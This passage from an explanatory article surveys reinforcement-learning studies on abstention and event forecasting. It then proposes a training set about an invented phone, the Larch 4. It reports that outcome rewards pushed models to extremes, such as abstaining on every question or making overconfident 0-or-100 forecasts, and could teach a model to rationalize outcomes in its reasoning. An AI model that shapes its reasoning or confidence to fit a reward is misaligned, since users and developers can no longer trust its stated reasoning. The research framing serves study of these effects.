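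The share of unanswerable training questions strongly affected how often the model abstained. In the original data, 12.4 percent of the easier questions had no answer, and the model rarely abstained. When the researchers raised the share to 50 percent, it abstained every time.

The point values help explain this. Consider a model that can't tell which questions have answers. If a share *u* of the questions has none, always abstaining earns *u* points per question. If the model can answer a share *a* of all questions exactly, always answering earns about 2*a*. Answering is therefore better when

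*a* > *u*/2

At 12.4 percent, the model needs exact answers to only 6.2 percent of the questions for guessing to be worthwhile, while at 50 percent it needs 25 percent. Before training, the model scored about 8 percent, between these thresholds. The calculation ignores partial credit and the earlier training on examples, but it shows how a reward can push a model from one extreme to the other before it has learned to tell the questions apart. Real use may resemble the 12.4 percent mix, since Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found false presuppositions in about 13 percent of the chatbot questions they read.

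The training also transferred badly. Zhou and colleagues tested their models on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, including 1,531 questions that the passages don't answer. The original model abstained on 1,266 of these, though it also abstained on 1,047 questions that did have answers. Reinforcement learning on the easier dated questions made the model better at answering questions about the past, but afterward it abstained on only 11 of the unanswerable SQuAD questions.

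### Rewards from real events

Some researchers have tested reinforcement learning on forecasts of events that had not yet happened, or on questions arranged to simulate that. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the model read earlier news headlines and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score, so a perfect forecast earned 0 and a completely wrong one earned −1. It saw the questions in chronological order and only once, because repeating them would have let it memorize the outcomes.

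The most accurate version was also trained on 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts. On 1,265 later questions, this fairly small model was more accurate than OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, but less accurate than the market. Its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for o1 and 0.151 for the market. Its calibration error was 0.062, compared with 0.093 for o1.

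The side effects depended on details of the algorithm. A standard version compares several forecasts for the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. This shrinks the penalty for a rare, serious mistake, so the model learned to be overconfident. About 39 percent of its forecasts were within 10 points of 0 or 100 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 100. Without the division, this share fell to 8 percent, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues then added penalties for such text, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) interprets extreme forecasts as a likely sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests ending training early.

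Later projects used the same basic idea. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that training on outcomes gave more accurate and better-calibrated forecasts than prompting did, even compared with much larger models. Its tests included 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureWorld* (2026) lets a model search the web for evidence on unresolved questions and rewards it once the outcome is known. Forecasts improved over eight days of training.

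A single outcome is a noisy training signal, because the reward penalizes even a good forecast whenever the less likely outcome occurs. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding individual outcomes can also teach a model to rationalize those outcomes in its reasoning.

These methods train a model to estimate how likely an event is, which is useful if the user wants a forecast. They don't train it to report the event's status. Suppose the only evidence for a launch on May 14 is an anonymous post, and the product comes out that day. A model that gave the launch a 95 percent chance would get a better reward than one that gave it 20 percent. Over many such cases, the model could learn how often anonymous posts are right. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the model told the user that the date came from an anonymous post.

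### A training example for rumors and schedules

One proposal that combines parts of these studies is to ask the same question many times with different dates and evidence, so that the correct answer changes too. None of the studies tested this proposal.

One example is the question "When does the Larch 4 come out?", about an invented phone. The prompt contains today's date and the pages a search found.

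| Today's date | Evidence in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Nothing about a Larch 4 | I can't find any mention of a Larch 4, including on the maker's website. |
| April 2 | A forum post gives May 14 and names no source | The maker hasn't announced the phone. A forum post gives May 14 without naming a source. |
| April 2 | A newspaper gives May 14, citing two suppliers | A newspaper reports May 14, citing suppliers. The maker hasn't confirmed it. |
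| April 2 | The maker's website promises the phone "this spring" | The maker says this spring but hasn't given a date. |
| April 2 | The maker's website gives May 14 | May 14, according to the maker. |
| June 20 | The same page from the maker, published in March | It was due on May 14. I haven't found a later source that confirms the release. |
| June 20 | The same page, and a newer one that gives September 8 | September 8. The maker has moved it from May 14. |

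Like the pairs in FalseQA, neighboring examples differ in one respect. The date May 14 appears in five of the seven examples, so a model can't succeed by copying it. A model that always replies that there is no official date also fails, because the maker has given one in the last three.

A teacher model could write critiques for these examples, as GPT-5.4 did for Ding's team. The candidate answer "It comes out on May 14" would be right if the maker's website gives that date and today is April 2. It would be wrong if the date comes from a forum or if today is June 20. Unlike the short questions in Ding's experiment, these examples would include the same answer in both right and wrong cases. The training loss could stay the same, with the evidence provided alongside the question and the date.

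Reinforcement learning could follow. Each example includes the correct status, so a grader could score an answer without waiting for the launch. It could reward the right status and a date no more precise than the source's, and penalize an unsupported date. The reward could also include Damani's confidence term for statements such as "the maker hasn't announced a date", which are true or false on the day of the answer.

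Developers would also need to mix ordinary questions into the training data, as Hu's team did. They would need to try several proportions of scheduled and unsupported events, because Zhou's model went from never abstaining to always abstaining when the proportion changed. Some examples should contain a convincing fake announcement on an unrelated website. Otherwise the model might learn to treat anything written like a press release as official.

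A model can't remember the answer for an invented product, but success with invented products might not carry over to real ones. The test should therefore use real products and laws from after the model's cutoff. Some of the products should already be on sale, to check that the model hasn't learned to call everything unfamiliar a rumor.
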